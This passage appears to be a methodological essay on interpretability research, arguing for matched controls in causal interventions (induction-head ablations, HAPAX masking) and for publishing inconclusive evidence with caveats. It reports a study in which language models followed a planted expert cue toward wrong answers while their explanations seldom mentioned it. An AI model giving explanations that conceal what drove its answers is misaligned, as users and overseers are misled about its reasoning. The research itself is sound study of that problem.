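*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposes a stricter kind of control. The study examined whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

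In one of these models, with 3 billion parameters, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the internal activity that tracked which option the expert had named. Erasing them changed the start of the explanation more than erasing random directions with similar geometry did. Directions fitted the same way to scrambled labels carried no information about the expert's choice, yet they reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The effect is therefore weaker evidence that the explanation used this information than the comparison with random directions suggested.

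The proposed standard is to count only the excess over such a control:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of a matched control

The control should match the real intervention as closely as possible, except for the variable the claim is about. The researcher should also report any remaining differences, including how much each intervention changes the model's activity. A smaller model passed the test on one measure, but the real intervention had changed its activity about three to twelve times as much as the controls had. That difference could itself explain the larger effect.

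Random heads are a weak control for induction heads because they may be less important to the model generally. Suppose that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy by 20 points and removing random heads lowers it by 3, a difference of 17 points. If removing heads with low induction scores but similar depth and general importance lowers it by 14, the effect specific to induction heads is only 6 points.

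Such heads may be hard to find, since the heads that matter for few-shot tasks also tend to have high induction scores. Researchers could instead leave each head in place and replace its output with the output it produces on a prompt that differs only in the token following the earlier match. The new output would be similar in size and general character but would lack the information needed for induction.

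Şahin and colleagues ran a control of this kind for the effect of HAPAX on copying by masking tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random tokens with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the normal model and 13.3 percent for the HAPAX model. Almost the whole drop therefore depended on which tokens HAPAX masked. However, the control matched only the number of masked tokens, not their predictability, and repeated tokens are easier to predict than average.

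Eftekharizadeh also warns against choosing an intervention based on the outcome it is meant to test. Sabry and Belz chose the length of their copying snippets partly based on few-shot performance in their smallest model. This could have exaggerated the snippets' benefit in that model, but it can't explain why they failed to help in the larger ones.

A negative result under this standard means only that the claim has not been established. The small effect of removing specialized induction heads from larger models doesn't prove that induction is unimportant in those models, because the remaining heads might also perform it. Likewise, a failed control would leave the majority claim unsupported but would not refute it.

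### Publishing inconclusive evidence

These standards could have kept the large-model hypothesis out of print, or at least out of the abstract. Olsson and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that indirect evidence would be common as interpretability advanced, that others could build on it, and that researchers should make it a norm to report such evidence even when it wasn't conclusive. They compared their approach to neuroscience, where researchers learn about the brain from its development and injuries as well as from direct experiments.

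Much of the later research supports the decision to publish the hypothesis before it could be tested at full scale. Yin and Steinhardt used the 2022 paper's definition of induction heads and its measure of in-context learning to separate two types of head. Şahin and colleagues designed their training method to test the link that the paper had proposed. The paper made this work easier by describing how it might be wrong. It also listed earlier results that seemed to conflict with its hypothesis, such as an experiment in which removing every word except the nouns from the context could improve predictions, and included comments from outside researchers who had looked for induction heads in other models. Nobody can know how the research would have gone without the paper, but others would have found the hypothesis much harder to examine if it had stayed private until it could be tested at full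 scale.

Later papers can repeat a claim without its caveats. According to Şahin and colleagues, researchers have cited the coincidence in training as evidence that a wide range of in-context abilities begins to emerge at that point. In their review of earlier work, Sabry and Belz cite Crosbie and Shutova's ablations as support for a causal role at scale, but do not mention there that the removed heads might have other functions.

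Leaving out caveats could matter for safety. Olsson and colleagues discussed the worry that in-context learning might involve mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs an optimization process of its own. They wrote that the primary mechanism appeared to be induction heads, "at least in small models", and that they had seen no evidence of mesa-optimization. Without the qualification about small models, readers would be reassured about large models when the evidence didn't support it.

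The evidence so far supports publishing such work, but with its assumptions listed as Lin and Liu propose. The 2022 team couldn't have named function-vector heads as a confound, because researchers first described them in 2023. But the team already knew that some induction heads had other abilities, and counted this in favor of the hypothesis. If the team had written down the assumption that induction heads do nothing else, it would have been clear from the start that these other abilities complicate removal experiments.
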